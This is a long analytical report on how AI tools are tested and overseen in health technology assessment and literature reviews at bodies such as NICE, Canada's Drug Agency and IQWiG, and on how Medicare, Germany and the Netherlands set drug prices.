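The share of errors that checkers catch also depends on the kind of error. At the crowdworkers' detection rates, a full check would leave about five errors if all 30 were wrong digits, but about 21 if all 30 broke a definition. A second checker would help much less with the definitions. If the 30 errors were split evenly between the two kinds and two people checked everything separately, about eight would remain, seven of them errors of definition. A clearer definition or a reviewer who knows the disease would probably help more with those than a second checker.

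The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 1% of the 970 correct values, they add about ten errors, nearly as many as the 12 they missed. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a wrong estimate of a drug's effect on survival affects an economic model's results far more than a wrong average age. A team with time to check only 200 values should therefore start with those that most affect the cost per QALY, and keep some time for a random sample of the rest.

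### Ways of organising the check

Literature-review teams were checking one another's work long before generative AI. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk for the evidence-review network Cochrane, Gartlehner (2025) gives error rates from earlier studies of three arrangements: one person extracting data alone, one person extracting and a second verifying, and two people extracting separately and comparing results. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* timed the first two arrangements on 75 trials.

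*AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of replacing one of the people with AI. Six teams with reviews already under way extracted 9,341 values from 63 studies in two ways, first with Anthropic's Claude extracting the data and a person verifying them, and also with people doing all the work. Judges who did not know which method had produced which value then checked the discrepancies against the original articles.

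| Design | Incorrect values | Typical time per study |
|---|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34–36% | 16 minutes |
| One person extracts, another verifies | 16–24% | 25 minutes |
| Two people extract separately | 14–16% | about 33 minutes, plus time to settle differences |
| People only, in the six reviews | 11.0% | 125 minutes |
| Claude extracts, a person verifies, in the six reviews | 9.0% | 84 minutes |

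Only the last two rows allow a direct comparison. The other rows combine error rates and times from different studies, and the 33 minutes is one person's time doubled. If the first two rows are taken at face value, a human verifier removes about 30% to 55% of a colleague's errors, so the 60% in the invented example is somewhat optimistic.

In the six reviews, the AI-assisted method was faster and at least as accurate, with major errors in 2.5% of values compared with 2.7% for people alone. The checkers missed some fabricated values, which made up 0.8% of the AI-assisted values, compared with 0.5% for people alone. These figures count only the errors left after checking, so they can't be used to work out what share the checkers caught. Classifying the errors also took some judgement, and newer models have replaced the versions of Claude that the teams used.

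Alternatively, a person can extract the data first, with the AI as the second reviewer. The person cannot defer to an answer they haven't seen, and disagreements show where to check again. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the AI's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false, with more false answers where the article did not report the value. A person still has to do a full extraction and then settle the disagreements, and an error that both the person and the AI make would go unnoticed. For screening, Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner published a plan in 2026 to test whether AI can find relevant studies that a single human reviewer wrongly excluded, according to Gartlehner's *Curriculum Vitae*.

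We found no test of requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. The closest study, by Beck and colleagues, compared people who only had to mark a figure as wrong with people who also had to enter the correct one. The extra work led participants to reject fewer figures, whether those figures were right or wrong. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between participants. An agency that requires written reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the software may therefore discourage disagreement. It could instead require a short reason for every decision, but this would mean more writing and is also untested.

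*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits of officials and a record of how often each one overrides the software. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. An official who rejects 1% of recommendations may be inattentive or may be using very accurate software. Planting a few known errors among the cases would show which, as long as somebody removed them before they affected a patient or a model.

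### The *Lancet* argument about symbolic reassurance

*Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, argues that a human in the loop is more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection in health care. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarised it for HIFA, a global health network. One objection is that clinicians often lack the time and means to question what the software produces, and tend to defer to it. The other objections would apply even to an attentive reviewer with plenty of time. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale, and one supposedly neutral reviewer may not detect harm to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

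Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that AI be one input among several in clinical discussions, that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The radiology results support the complaint about deference, but the checks in the six literature reviews were more than "symbolic". In those reviews, a person verifying Claude's work did at least as well as people working without it. They could compare each value with the original article, but a reviewer who sees only a predicted risk or a proposed denial may have nothing comparable to check it against. Better checking would do less to address the point about inequality, as KFF's example of biased risk scores illustrates.

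No direct reply to the Viewpoint has turned up, but *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, addresses the same problem. It argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as probable cancer, but the doctor judges it to be a harmless cyst. To override the tool, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be blamed if the tool was right. Disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, as it did for the crowdworkers who had to enter a correction.

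Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* keeps human reviewers but requires them to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. An agency could check these conditions before relying on a reviewer, but a reviewer who met them all could still miss errors.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people with access to the same AI. If that also held for extracting trial data, reviewers' changes could make the results worse on average, and an agency would need to test its reviewers as well as its software. It could do so only where someone can establish the right answer, so it couldn't test value judgements this way.

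## How review is organised in agencies and evidence teams

Assessment bodies are mostly still testing AI, and their staff still do the usual work alongside it. NICE has published plans and deadlines, and Canada's Drug Agency has published detailed test results. IQWiG was still waiting for suitable software in early 2025. The fullest description of AI in regular use comes from a consultancy that sells this work and so has an interest in making its use of AI sound safe.

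### What NICE is planning, testing and using

NICE's 2026/27 delivery plan sets a goal of halving staff time per piece of guidance by 2030. Under the plan, every AI tool goes through five stages (scan, assess, pilot, scale and embed), so a tool should spread to more teams only after a trial. The directorate that assesses devices and digital products is the first test case for building AI into normal work, ahead of the teams that appraise medicines. NICE does not state what results a tool must achieve to move to the next stage.

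Little of this is routine yet. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* records that the agency "began testing and implementing" AI in how it develops guidelines, but does not name the steps. IQWiG's *Information Retrieval Meeting (IRM 2024)* (2024) mentions an earlier pilot that used a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, to exclude animal studies automatically. NICE also plans to give all its staff generative AI tools and basic training during 2026/27. None of these documents describes AI as a routine part of appraising a medicine.

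NICE has two "sandboxes" where staff can try out AI without affecting live guidance. The regulatory sandbox, the HTA Innovation Laboratory, ran the tests on economic models. In the technical sandbox, the AI Research Environment, NICE applies AI to particular tasks. Sonabend-Friend and colleagues describe internal tests in which the testing software runs separately from NICE's production servers and records each configuration. Analysts can adjust only settings that NICE has defined in advance, which should make tests easier for colleagues to repeat. According to Sonabend-Friend, the experiments also measure time saved and compare the tool with people, which would fill a gap left by the laboratory's tests.

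Trials of AI on literature reviews are less advanced. NICE intends to draft a plan for them, but even the drafting depends on copyright approval. A review can involve hundreds of journal articles, and a licence to read an article doesn't necessarily allow the reader to load it into another company's software. *Development of an Evaluation Instrument on Artificial Intelligence Search Tools* (2024), from Canada's Drug Agency, reports the same obstacle with some tools, which required staff to upload full articles in breach of licence agreements.

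NICE's longer-term ideas go much further. Those Sonabend-Friend lists for the laboratory include software that would carry out a whole systematic review and be "trusted to perform without human intervention". This is only a research idea, but it conflicts with NICE's position statement, in which NICE asks for a capable and informed human in the loop. NICE would have to change either the idea or the statement before using such a system.

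In DHSC's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026), the UK health department and NICE agreed that NICE would aim to complete ten "end-to-end" evaluations of its own uses of AI by the end of March 2027. A completed evaluation counts towards the goal whether or not the tool succeeds, so the target gives NICE no reason to pass a weak tool.

### What halving staff time would mean for review

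The 2030 goal could make it harder to protect time for checking. Suppose a piece of guidance takes 1,000 staff hours, including 300 for checking evidence and calculations. To reach 500 hours without reducing checking, NICE would have to cut everything else from 700 hours to 200. If the software's output needed another 50 hours of checking, only 150 would remain for everything else. NICE could instead halve the time for every task, but staff would then have 150 hours to check work that software had partly written.

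Some time savings don't affect review. NICE reports that it sped up its medicines evaluations by 30% over two years by changing how it plans and manages them, and that a new system for sharing committee documents cut administration time by 25%. A faster evaluation does not necessarily use fewer staff hours, but the cut in administration time suggests that there is time to save outside the analysis.

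NICE could also meet the goal by moving work to external assessment groups and committee members, who are not NICE staff. If AI-assisted submissions took them longer to check, NICE's staff hours could fall while total human effort rose. The delivery plan does not specify whether NICE will count their time.

The measures in NICE's draft *Corporate Business Plan 2026/27* would be slow to reveal weaker checking. The plan sets several speed targets for medicines, including publishing 60% of final guidance within 240 working days of inviting the company to take part. Its only target for mistakes in published guidance is a maximum of three corrections a year, which covers clinical guidelines rather than medicines appraisals. A correction also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, so less careful checking might lower the count. NICE would learn more by tracking how many errors reviewers find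 before publication relative to the hours they spend looking.

### How Canada's Drug Agency judges search tools

In late 2023, the information specialists at Canada's Drug Agency, who design and run its literature searches, listed 51 search tools. They rejected eight because they could not tell what data the tools searched, and nine because the tools were unavailable. They tested and scored the 17 that met all their criteria, then used the exercise to create a worksheet that anyone can use to judge a new tool.

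The evaluator first answers eight questions about the tool, such as who developed it, what it costs and where its data come from. The evaluator then checks it against thirteen criteria, including whether it complies with copyright law and whether the agency can verify its performance. The tool passes only if the answer to each is "yes" or "unsure". If it passes, the evaluator runs test searches and scores it from 0 to 3 on each of ten attributes, including efficiency, reliability and replicability.

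| Total score | What the agency suggests |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Look again only if new developments, recommendations or studies justify it |
| 11–20 | Proceed with caution, and only as a supplement to usual practice |
| 21–30 | Consider making the tool part of the search method |

Featherstone's *A test-and-learn program to advance information retrieval methods with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a talk by the agency's acting head of research information, includes a completed worksheet for Microsoft Copilot. Copilot scored 13, with full marks for being easy to adopt and fitting the agency's systems, but 0 for replicability. The evaluator noted that it was unclear whether Copilot saved time.

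The total gives every attribute the same weight, so a tool with full marks for everything except replicability would score 27 and reach the top band. Poor replicability would be a serious fault in a systematic review, which others should be able to repeat. The individual scores therefore matter more than the total. It is also generous to accept "unsure" when asking whether the agency can verify a tool's performance, though this lets a promising tool reach the test searches.

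The agency next compared Copilot and two other tools with its usual methods. Specialists reran the original searches for completed projects, then searched again with each tool. On average across six projects, Copilot found 24% of the studies they wanted and took 0.96 hours per search, while the usual search found 99% and took 2.88 hours. The specialists had mixed opinions of Copilot, and Featherstone calls the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

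These tests took place in 2024, and newer language models may do better. Even in 2024, the tools had some value as an addition to the usual search, because they occasionally found studies it had missed. Those extra studies were more likely to affect the findings in complex projects. Canada's Drug Agency's *Evolving our Methods Through a Test and Learn Program* (2026) also reports modest time savings when AI suggested keywords for a search. The agency now takes what Featherstone's *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* (2026) calls a "fit for purpose" approach, in which specialists use particular tools for particular tasks or types of project.

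### A search assistant that runs beside a person

The agency has since built its own tool for searching grey literature (reports, guidelines and policy documents that academic journals do not publish). For one type of product, specialists check as many as 79 websites by hand, which takes about 12.5 hours. For rapid reviews, the tool is meant to cut two to four hours of manual searching to less than ten minutes. Trowman and colleagues summarise discussions in which delegates wanted agencies to start with small, repetitive tasks, and working through a fixed list of websites is a good example.

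The assistant uses AI sparingly. A search engine looks for pages on the listed sites, and conventional code extracts each document's title and year. If the code fails, the assistant uses a small language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, instead. Haiku is instructed to use only the text provided, and to leave the year blank and explain why if it can't find one. If the specialist asks, a larger model, Claude Sonnet, scores each result from 0 to 10 for relevance and gives a brief reason.

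For every result, the assistant keeps the web address, the query that found it and the method that extracted its details. This would help a colleague trace a wrong date to its source. Featherstone does not mention a record of what the specialist did next, such as ignoring a report because Claude had given it a 2. A low score is an automated recommendation not to open the document, so the agency would need that record to find out how often people follow the scores without checking the documents.

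The agency plans to test the assistant in six projects. In each, one specialist will do the usual search and another will use the assistant for the grey literature. Only the results of the usual search will go forward to screening, so a report that the assistant misses cannot affect the assessment. The agency will compare the time taken and the documents found, and ask the specialists about their experience. The test will take extra staff time, and six projects are too few to reveal rare failures, but they should show whether the assistant regularly misses documents that a person finds.

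### IQWiG's two human screeners

Waffenschmidt's *Could large language models and/or AI-based automation tools assist the screening process?* (2025), a talk by IQWiG's head of information management, describes the standard method for selecting studies. Two people screen the records independently and settle their differences by discussion. IQWiG's searches mostly return between 100 and 5,000 records. As a rule of thumb, for every 1,000 records, reviewers read 100 articles in full and include ten studies.

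*A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026) reports that IQWiG's *General Methods* allow validated classifiers and other machine-learning methods to assist with screening titles and abstracts. The *General Methods* also support using machine learning to develop search strategies. Allowing software to assist does not settle whether it may replace one of the two screeners.

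IQWiG has tested software that reorders records as screeners make decisions, moving those most likely to be relevant to the top. After reading half the records, screeners had seen 88% of the relevant ones with EPPI-Reviewer across ten screenings, and 66% with Rayyan across seven. A random order would give about 50%. Results varied widely, from 43% to 100% with EPPI-Reviewer and from 0% to 100% with Rayyan.

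A bad ranking does no harm if people read the whole list. But ranking saves much reading only if they stop early, and Waffenschmidt reports that there was still no validated rule for when to stop. If a search contained ten relevant records and the ranking was as bad as EPPI-Reviewer's worst, a team that stopped halfway would miss about six of them.

In February 2025, Waffenschmidt said IQWiG was waiting for software that uses language models, since it did not seem feasible for the team to program its own. One possibility was to use a language model as the second screener. IQWiG's *Information Retrieval Meeting* (2026) reports on a conference that IQWiG hosted in April 2026 about language models in daily search work. One message from a workshop co-led by an IQWiG employee was that there is "no shortcut" to testing a tool, and that testing can take as long as a systematic search without AI.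 The account does not describe IQWiG using language models routinely in its own assessments.

### A contractor's checkpoints

Published reviews are a poor guide to how drug companies use AI. Abogunrin and colleagues, two of whom work for the drug company Roche, found 111 health reviews that reported using AI. Academics alone wrote 103 of the 112 articles on these reviews, and only two articles involved the drug industry. They conclude that no AI worked fully autonomously and that people played a critical role at every stage. However, they describe one review in which software screened citations automatically and another in which it analysed themes without human intervention. A general statement that people oversaw the work therefore doesn't show that someone checked every step.

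Abogunrin and colleagues also argue that slow adoption of AI by assessment bodies could hold back assessments that are updated as new evidence appears. This is the view of Roche employees, not a company policy statement, but Roche would benefit from faster reviews of its medicines.

*Responsible AI Adoption in HEOR Through Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Frameworks*, by Marwaha, Kaur and colleagues, describes a complete workflow in which the AI's output is always advisory and fixed rules determine when an expert must step in. It is only a conference abstract, and all of its authors work for Pharmacoevidence, a consultancy, so this is a vendor's account of its own service.

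| Step | What the AI proposes | What people do | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | As second reviewer, whether to include each record, with a confidence score and reasons | Rule on disagreements and low-confidence answers | 95% on average (89–99%) |
| Data extraction | Values from each study, as second reviewer or assistant | Settle points of judgement and context | 95% |
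| Quality appraisal | A rating of each study's quality | Settle ratings and correct the AI's excessive caution | 78% |
| Reports and dossiers | Draft text | Finalise the framing, interpretation and regulatory details | 92% with text that experts approved |
| Analysis | Findings, charts and statistical code | Review them for logic and fit with the methods | Not given |

Agreement was lowest for quality appraisal, which also requires more judgement than copying a number. The firm requires expert review at this step. The AI gives reasons for its screening decisions, but Marwaha and colleagues do not say whether reviewers record why they accept or reject those decisions.

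In screening, 5% of records went to a person for a ruling, which would be 500 in a search with 10,000 records. On the other 9,500, the AI and the first reviewer agreed and the AI was confident. If both wrongly excluded a trial, nobody would look at it again. Two human screeners can also make the same mistake, so this arrangement is not necessarily worse, but an agreement figure cannot show which is safer.

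Marwaha and colleagues also do not report how often disagreements were resolved in the AI's favour. Suppose all 500 records were disagreements, which would put agreement at 95% however they were resolved. If the person ruling on them sided with the AI in 450 cases, the AI would be catching many of the first reviewer's mistakes, but if she sided with it in only 50, it would mostly be creating extra work.

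The firm calls all of this "human in the loop", but the order of work differs between steps. *Integration of Generative AI with Human Expertise in HEOR* (2025) uses that term when the AI leads and people validate its work, and "AI-in-the-loop" when people lead and use the AI to verify theirs. Drafting a dossier fits the first description. Screening with the AI as second reviewer is closer to the second, if the person decides before seeing the AI's answer. Automation bias makes an answer harder to reject once a person has seen it, so companies should state who worked first as well as that a person took part.

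### One number from trial report to committee paper

A hazard ratio can illustrate what a useful record would contain. Suppose some patients in the trial of the invented medicine had already tried another drug, and NICE is appraising the medicine only for them. The trial report gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.62 for all patients, meaning that those on the new medicine died at 62% of the rate of those on current treatment. For those who had already tried another drug, it is 0.74.

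In the company's model, a hazard ratio of 0.62 produces a gain of 0.8 QALYs and 0.74 a gain of 0.6, so the choice between them determines whether the severity-weighted result falls inside NICE's range. The software's mistake here is subtler than the AI-invented numbers that *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns about, because it extracts 0.62, a real figure from the right report.

| Who | What they do | What the record should contain |
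|---|---|---|
| Company's evidence analyst | Runs the software, which extracts 0.62 | Report and page, tool and version, full prompt, date, analyst's name |
| Company's second reviewer | Changes 0.62 to 0.74 | Both values, page for the new one, reason ("appraisal covers previously treated patients only"), reviewer's name |
| Company's modeller | Enters 0.74 in the model | Model version and cell, change in the result from 0.8 to 0.6 QALYs, modeller's name |
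| External group's analyst | Keeps 0.74 and adds a scenario with 0.62 | Pages checked, reason ("few previously treated patients, so 0.74 is uncertain"), analyst's name |
| Author of the committee paper | Presents both results | Source of each value, note that software extracted the first one and a person changed it, author's name |

The prompt helps to explain the mistake. If it read "extract the hazard ratio for death", it did not specify which patients, and the software may have made the same mistake in other trials. A reviewer who sees the prompt knows to recheck every value extracted with it, whereas without it she would correct only one number.

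The reason for the change matters because the second reviewer made a judgement as well as correcting an error. Results for a small group of patients are less certain, and 0.62 may be the better estimate if earlier treatment is unlikely to alter how well the medicine works. An entry that read only "0.62 changed to 0.74" would hide that judgement from the external group. If the entry gives the reason, the group's analysts can disagree with it, and the committee can decide which result to believe.

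These items come from several sources, most of which apply to whole projects rather than single numbers. According to Waffenschmidt, authors who follow PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, should name their screening software and version and describe how they validated it. ELEVATE-GenAI, a reporting guideline from an ISPOR working group, covers health economics research that uses large language models. Under this guideline, authors should describe the model and report how accurate and reproducible its output was.

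The *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, written for developers of clinical guidelines, asks for the wording of prompts and the role that the tool was told to play. The Canadian guidance on real-world evidence also covers prompts and versions, but it asks companies to disclose less about reviewers than a name and a reason for each change. The principles from NICE's laboratory call for a way to track and audit AI output but do not specify what the log should contain. The Canadian search assistant links each result to its source, but this is a design feature, not a rule that binds companies.

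A complete log would also show how often reviewers overrule the software, a figure missing from the accounts by NICE, Canada's Drug Agency, IQWiG and Pharmacoevidence. If a company's reviewers had changed 40 of 1,000 extracted values, 30 of them because the software had picked the wrong group of patients, the external group would know to check the choice of patient group first. If the reviewers had changed none, the external group could recheck a sample against the trial reports.

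## Price setting and negotiation: formulas, forecasts and surveys of payers

Public payers used fixed rules to limit drug prices long before anyone suggested using AI for it. Legislators or officials choose a rule, and a calculation then produces a cap for each medicine without anyone weighing the individual case. Neither the US nor Germany lets a rule settle the whole price, and the point where people take over is a useful guide to what software could do.

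### Prices abroad

Under external reference pricing, a country caps what it pays for a medicine based on prices in other countries. Suppose the cap is the average price in three neighbouring countries, where a pack costs €900, €1,000 and €1,100. A spreadsheet can calculate the cap of €1,000, but people still have to choose the countries, how to convert currencies, and whether to use the average price or the lowest, which would reduce the cap to €900.

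The rule also works only if countries pay the published prices. If each neighbour has negotiated a confidential discount and pays €700, the cap is 43% higher than what any of them pays. Someone checking the calculation would miss the error, because it is in the inputs.

The US may adopt a rule of this kind for Medicare, its public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In December 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed linking the price of some brand-name drugs to prices in comparable countries, according to *Implications of Medicare Negotiation and Most-Favored-Nation Pricing for Cancer Medicine Costs*. Medicare already sets prices another way, by combining a formula with bargaining.

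### Medicare's ceiling and first offer

US law used to prohibit the health secretary from negotiating drug prices directly with companies. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 ended that ban (Akin Gump, 2024), and CMS now negotiates maximum prices for a limited number of drugs each year. Medicare spends heavily on these drugs, and they have no generic competitors.

The law caps the price CMS may offer. Healthcare Economist (2024), an economist's blog, sets out the calculation, which for a drug sold in pharmacies comes down to this:

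ceiling = the lower of (average net price to Medicare drug plans) and (set percentage × average price to non-federal buyers)

The first figure is what the insurance plans pay after rebates, weighted by how many people each plan covers. The second is a percentage of what the company charges buyers other than the federal government, and the percentage depends on how long ago the drug was licensed. Suppose the plans pay $300 for a month's supply, other buyers pay $480 and the percentage is 75%. The second figure is then $360, so the ceiling is $300, the lower of the two, and no one has to exercise judgement to calculate it.

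CMS has much more discretion over its first offer. According to the contents list of CMS's original guidance, officials identify what the drug treats and which other drugs could treat the same conditions, set a starting price based on those alternatives, and then adjust it for clinical benefit. Pink Sheet's *Medicare Price Negotiations* reports that CMS prioritized the alternatives' prices and comparative benefits over factors specific to the drug, including the company's research and production costs, its patents and any federal funding for the drug's development.

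The choice of alternatives can greatly change the starting price. Suppose two brand-name alternatives cost $250 and $150 a month and account for 60% and 40% of use. If officials weight the prices by use, the starting price is $210. Adding a $10 generic that accounts for half of all use, with the brand-name drugs sharing the other half in the same proportion, lowers it to $110. Software could list the candidates and calculate both figures, but deciding whether the generic is a realistic substitute for most patients is a clinical judgement, much like a NICE committee's choice of comparator.

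### How Medicare priced Eliquis

Eliquis, which prevents blood clots and strokes, was one of the ten drugs in the first round of Medicare's price negotiations. Medicare spent $16.48 billion on it for 3.7 million people, more than on any other pharmacy drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *HHS Releases Prices for Medicare Negotiated Drugs*.

CMS publishes an explanation of each negotiated price but removes proprietary information (CMS, *Selected Drugs and Negotiated Prices*). The table traces the Eliquis negotiation. It draws on CMS's description of its method and on summaries of the explanations by the pharmacy association AMCP (*CMS Issues Explanations for the MFPs for the Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*) and the consultancy Lumanity.

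| Step | What CMS did | Arithmetic or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Applied the formula in the law | Arithmetic |
| Alternatives | Chose the drugs to compare with Eliquis, leaving out warfarin, an old generic | Judgement |
| Starting price | Took it from the alternatives' net prices | Arithmetic, once officials had chosen the alternatives |
| Clinical benefit | Compared the drugs on selected outcomes and considered patients' experience | Judgement |
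| Company's data | Considered costs, patents, sales and federal support | Judgement |
| Bargaining | Made an offer on 1 February 2024, declined the written counteroffer, held three meetings and raised its offer at least once | Judgement |
| Agreed price | $231 a month from 2026 | Outcome of the bargaining |
| Later years | Raises the price in line with consumer inflation | Arithmetic |

CMS gave no reason for leaving out warfarin. Lumanity suggests that warfarin's side effects and interactions with other drugs may explain the decision, and notes that patients and doctors wrote to CMS about how much better the newer drugs were. For Januvia, a diabetes drug, CMS did include cheap generics such as metformin. Both choices may be medically sound, but without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether CMS applied the same test to each drug.

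Patients also gave their views directly. CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program Patient-Focused Listening Session* (2023) describes an October 2023 session at which randomly selected speakers discussed how Eliquis compared with the alternatives and which needs it met. No formula converts this evidence into dollars, so officials had to decide how much weight to give it.

AMCP found that CMS does not explain how it weighed the factors or whether each one raised or lowered its offer. *Three Takeaways from the CMS MFP Justifications for IPAY 2026* (2025), by the consultancy Avalere, reaches the same conclusion about the companies' own data. Nobody outside the negotiation can therefore work out how CMS arrived at $231.

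Comparisons with other prices don't settle whether Medicare's negotiated price for Eliquis was fair. The drug's manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb, objected that the price did not reflect its clinical and economic value. The company later offered Eliquis directly to patients for $346 a month, 50% more than Medicare's price and far more than the average price in comparable countries, according to KFF's *Eliquis’s New Lower Direct-to-Consumer Price is Still Higher Than Medicare’s Negotiated Price*.

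The explanations would also be a poor way to find out whether AI had influenced a price. According to AMCP, they cover the drug's uses, the alternatives, the outcomes compared, the studies cited and summaries of the meetings. If software had proposed the alternatives or a target price, those items might not reveal it.

Drug companies have criticised the choice of alternatives too. Wagner, McRae and colleagues at the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed body, checked all 65 alternatives in the first round for *Evaluating Therapeutic Alternative Selection in Medicare's Initial Drug Price Negotiation Explanations*. They found that only 12 matched the negotiated drug's mechanism of action, class and route of administration. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because drugs that work differently can still be realistic options for the same patient. Avalere found that companies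 often proposed narrower lists than CMS did, and a narrow list is likely to suit a company if it leaves out cheap generics.

### How far bargaining moves the price

The law firm Manatt estimates that the 15 prices due to take effect in 2027 average about 28% below the ceilings set by the formula. Outsiders can only estimate these ceilings, which depend on confidential prices. The discounts also vary so widely between drugs that a single formula is unlikely to have produced them. CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, a fact sheet on the 2027 prices, shows discounts off the list price ranging from 38% for the movement disorder drug Austedo to 85% for the diabetes drug Janumet.

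CMS has completed three rounds of Medicare drug price negotiation. The figures for 2028 come from CMS's fact sheet for that year, *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, and from McCrear (2026), *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028*.

| Year prices take effect | Drugs | Agreed while exchanging offers | Of these, at the company's proposed price | Company accepted CMS's final written offer | Estimated net saving |
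|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 22% |
| 2027 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 44% |
| 2028 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 45% |

The savings do not measure how well CMS bargained, because each round covered different drugs. But the table shows that many prices changed through discussion. CMS raised its offer for every drug in all three rounds, and in the first round it moved further than the company did in six of the ten negotiations.

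All 38 negotiations ended in agreement, but this doesn't prove that the companies thought the prices fair. *Negotiating Medicare Drug Prices* explains that a company that refuses the final offer has to pay a heavy tax unless it withdraws all its products from Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Software trained on these negotiations would partly learn what companies will accept under that threat.

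If CMS has already negotiated the price of a drug that is an alternative to a newly selected one, it can use that price in preparing its first offer, so an early misjudgement could affect several later prices. CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program Final Guidance* allows it to reopen a price on certain grounds, such as a new use for the drug or a material change in one of the negotiating factors. The first drug renegotiated was Tradjenta, a diabetes treatment. El Cronista's *Medicare announces discounts of up to 84% on these 13 prescription drugs* reports that CMS had set its 2027 price at $78 a month and that the renegotiated price for 2028 is $81.

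### Germany and the Netherlands

In Germany, a medicine's benefit is publicly judged before its price is negotiated. When a company launches a new medicine, it sends a dossier to the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what the statutory health insurance funds cover. The committee usually asks IQWiG to assess the dossier. Within six months of the launch, the committee rates the medicine's added benefit over an existing treatment as major, considerable, minor, unproven or impossible to quantify.

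The national association of health insurance funds then negotiates the price with the company. If they fail to agree, an arbitration board sets it. No formula converts a rating such as "considerable" added benefit into a price. But a medicine with no proven added benefit should generally cost no more than the treatment it was compared with, so in those cases the rating largely determines the price.

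This separation makes it easier to see where software might influence the result. If AI helped to draft an assessment that led to a rating of "considerable" instead of "minor", the company and doctors could challenge the reasoning before anyone discussed the price. In the US, CMS both judges the benefit and negotiates the price, and it doesn't publish how one affected the other. Germany also has an arbitration board to which the two sides can make their case when they cannot agree, whereas a US company has to accept CMS's final offer or face the consequences of refusing it.

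The Netherlands also assesses a medicine before negotiating, but the negotiation is less open. *The role of budget impact in reimbursement decisions in The Netherlands*, a study based on interviews with decision-makers and company representatives, describes how the health minister receives advice from the Dutch assessment body and chooses whether to pay for the medicine directly or negotiate first. The ministry's negotiators follow the advice closely, but they can also consider rival medicines for the same illness or seek a bigger discount if competitors are about to enter the market. The minister reports the savings to parliament each year without disclosing confidential terms. Members of parliament can therefore see how much the negotiations saved, but not whether a particular deal was good or what part a forecast played in it.

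### What goes into an AI price forecast

A price forecast estimates what a payer is likely to accept. To produce one, software needs a record of earlier medicines: the diseases they treat, their trial results, how assessment bodies judged them, what competing medicines cost, how many patients needed them and what price the payer agreed to. It uses patterns in these cases to estimate a price or price range for the new medicine. This does not necessarily require AI. *Selected drugs, therapeutic alternatives, and price benchmarks for IPAY 2027* (Sullivan, Cousin and colleagues, 2025) proposed therapeutic alternatives for the drugs in Medicare's second round of price negotiations and estimated price benchmarks before CMS announced the results.

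Language models can also help with competitor analysis by collecting rivals' trial results, launch plans and published assessments, and summarising how payers responded to them. In negotiations, they can suggest an opening offer, prepare counterarguments or estimate whether the other side will accept a 20% discount. People can check the facts in a competitor analysis against a source, but not a suggested offer, because its value depends on how the other side will react.

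Sometimes the hardest part of setting a price is predicting a human judgement. In England, a company can calculate the highest extra cost that would keep the invented medicine within NICE's range. With the severity weight, that cost is £33,600 per patient if the committee credits the medicine with 0.8 QALYs, and £25,200 if it credits 0.6. Software can do both calculations, but the company still has to predict how many QALYs the committee will accept.

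Someone with the authority to set a public price must still decide it, whoever makes the forecast. In the US this is CMS together with the company, in the Netherlands the minister, and in Germany the negotiators or the arbitration board. But a forecast could influence them. Suppose a negotiator plans to aim for €600 a pack, and software predicts €800. If she gives the prediction a weight of 0.5, as the family doctors in the experiments on advice roughly did, she will aim for €700. On 10,000 packs, that would cost the payer an extra €1 million. Writing down a target and a maximum price before looking at the forecast would at least make this influence visible.

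Inside a drug company, a country manager, a pricing committee or the board may approve a price. Surveys of payers do not show who approves it, or whether they can override a price suggested by software. NICE's position statement on AI covers the evidence a company submits, but not how the company chose its price. A company could therefore declare every use of AI in its economic model without having to mention that software suggested the price entered in it.

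A useful company policy would name the person who approves the price and require a record of the forecast, the final price and the reason for any difference. It would also forbid staff to enter a payer's confidential terms into an outside service. Companies may have such policies internally, but *Unlocking AI's Potential in Pricing and Reimbursement*, by Arcà, Torres Ames and colleagues, reported "limited experience and policy development" across pricing and reimbursement.

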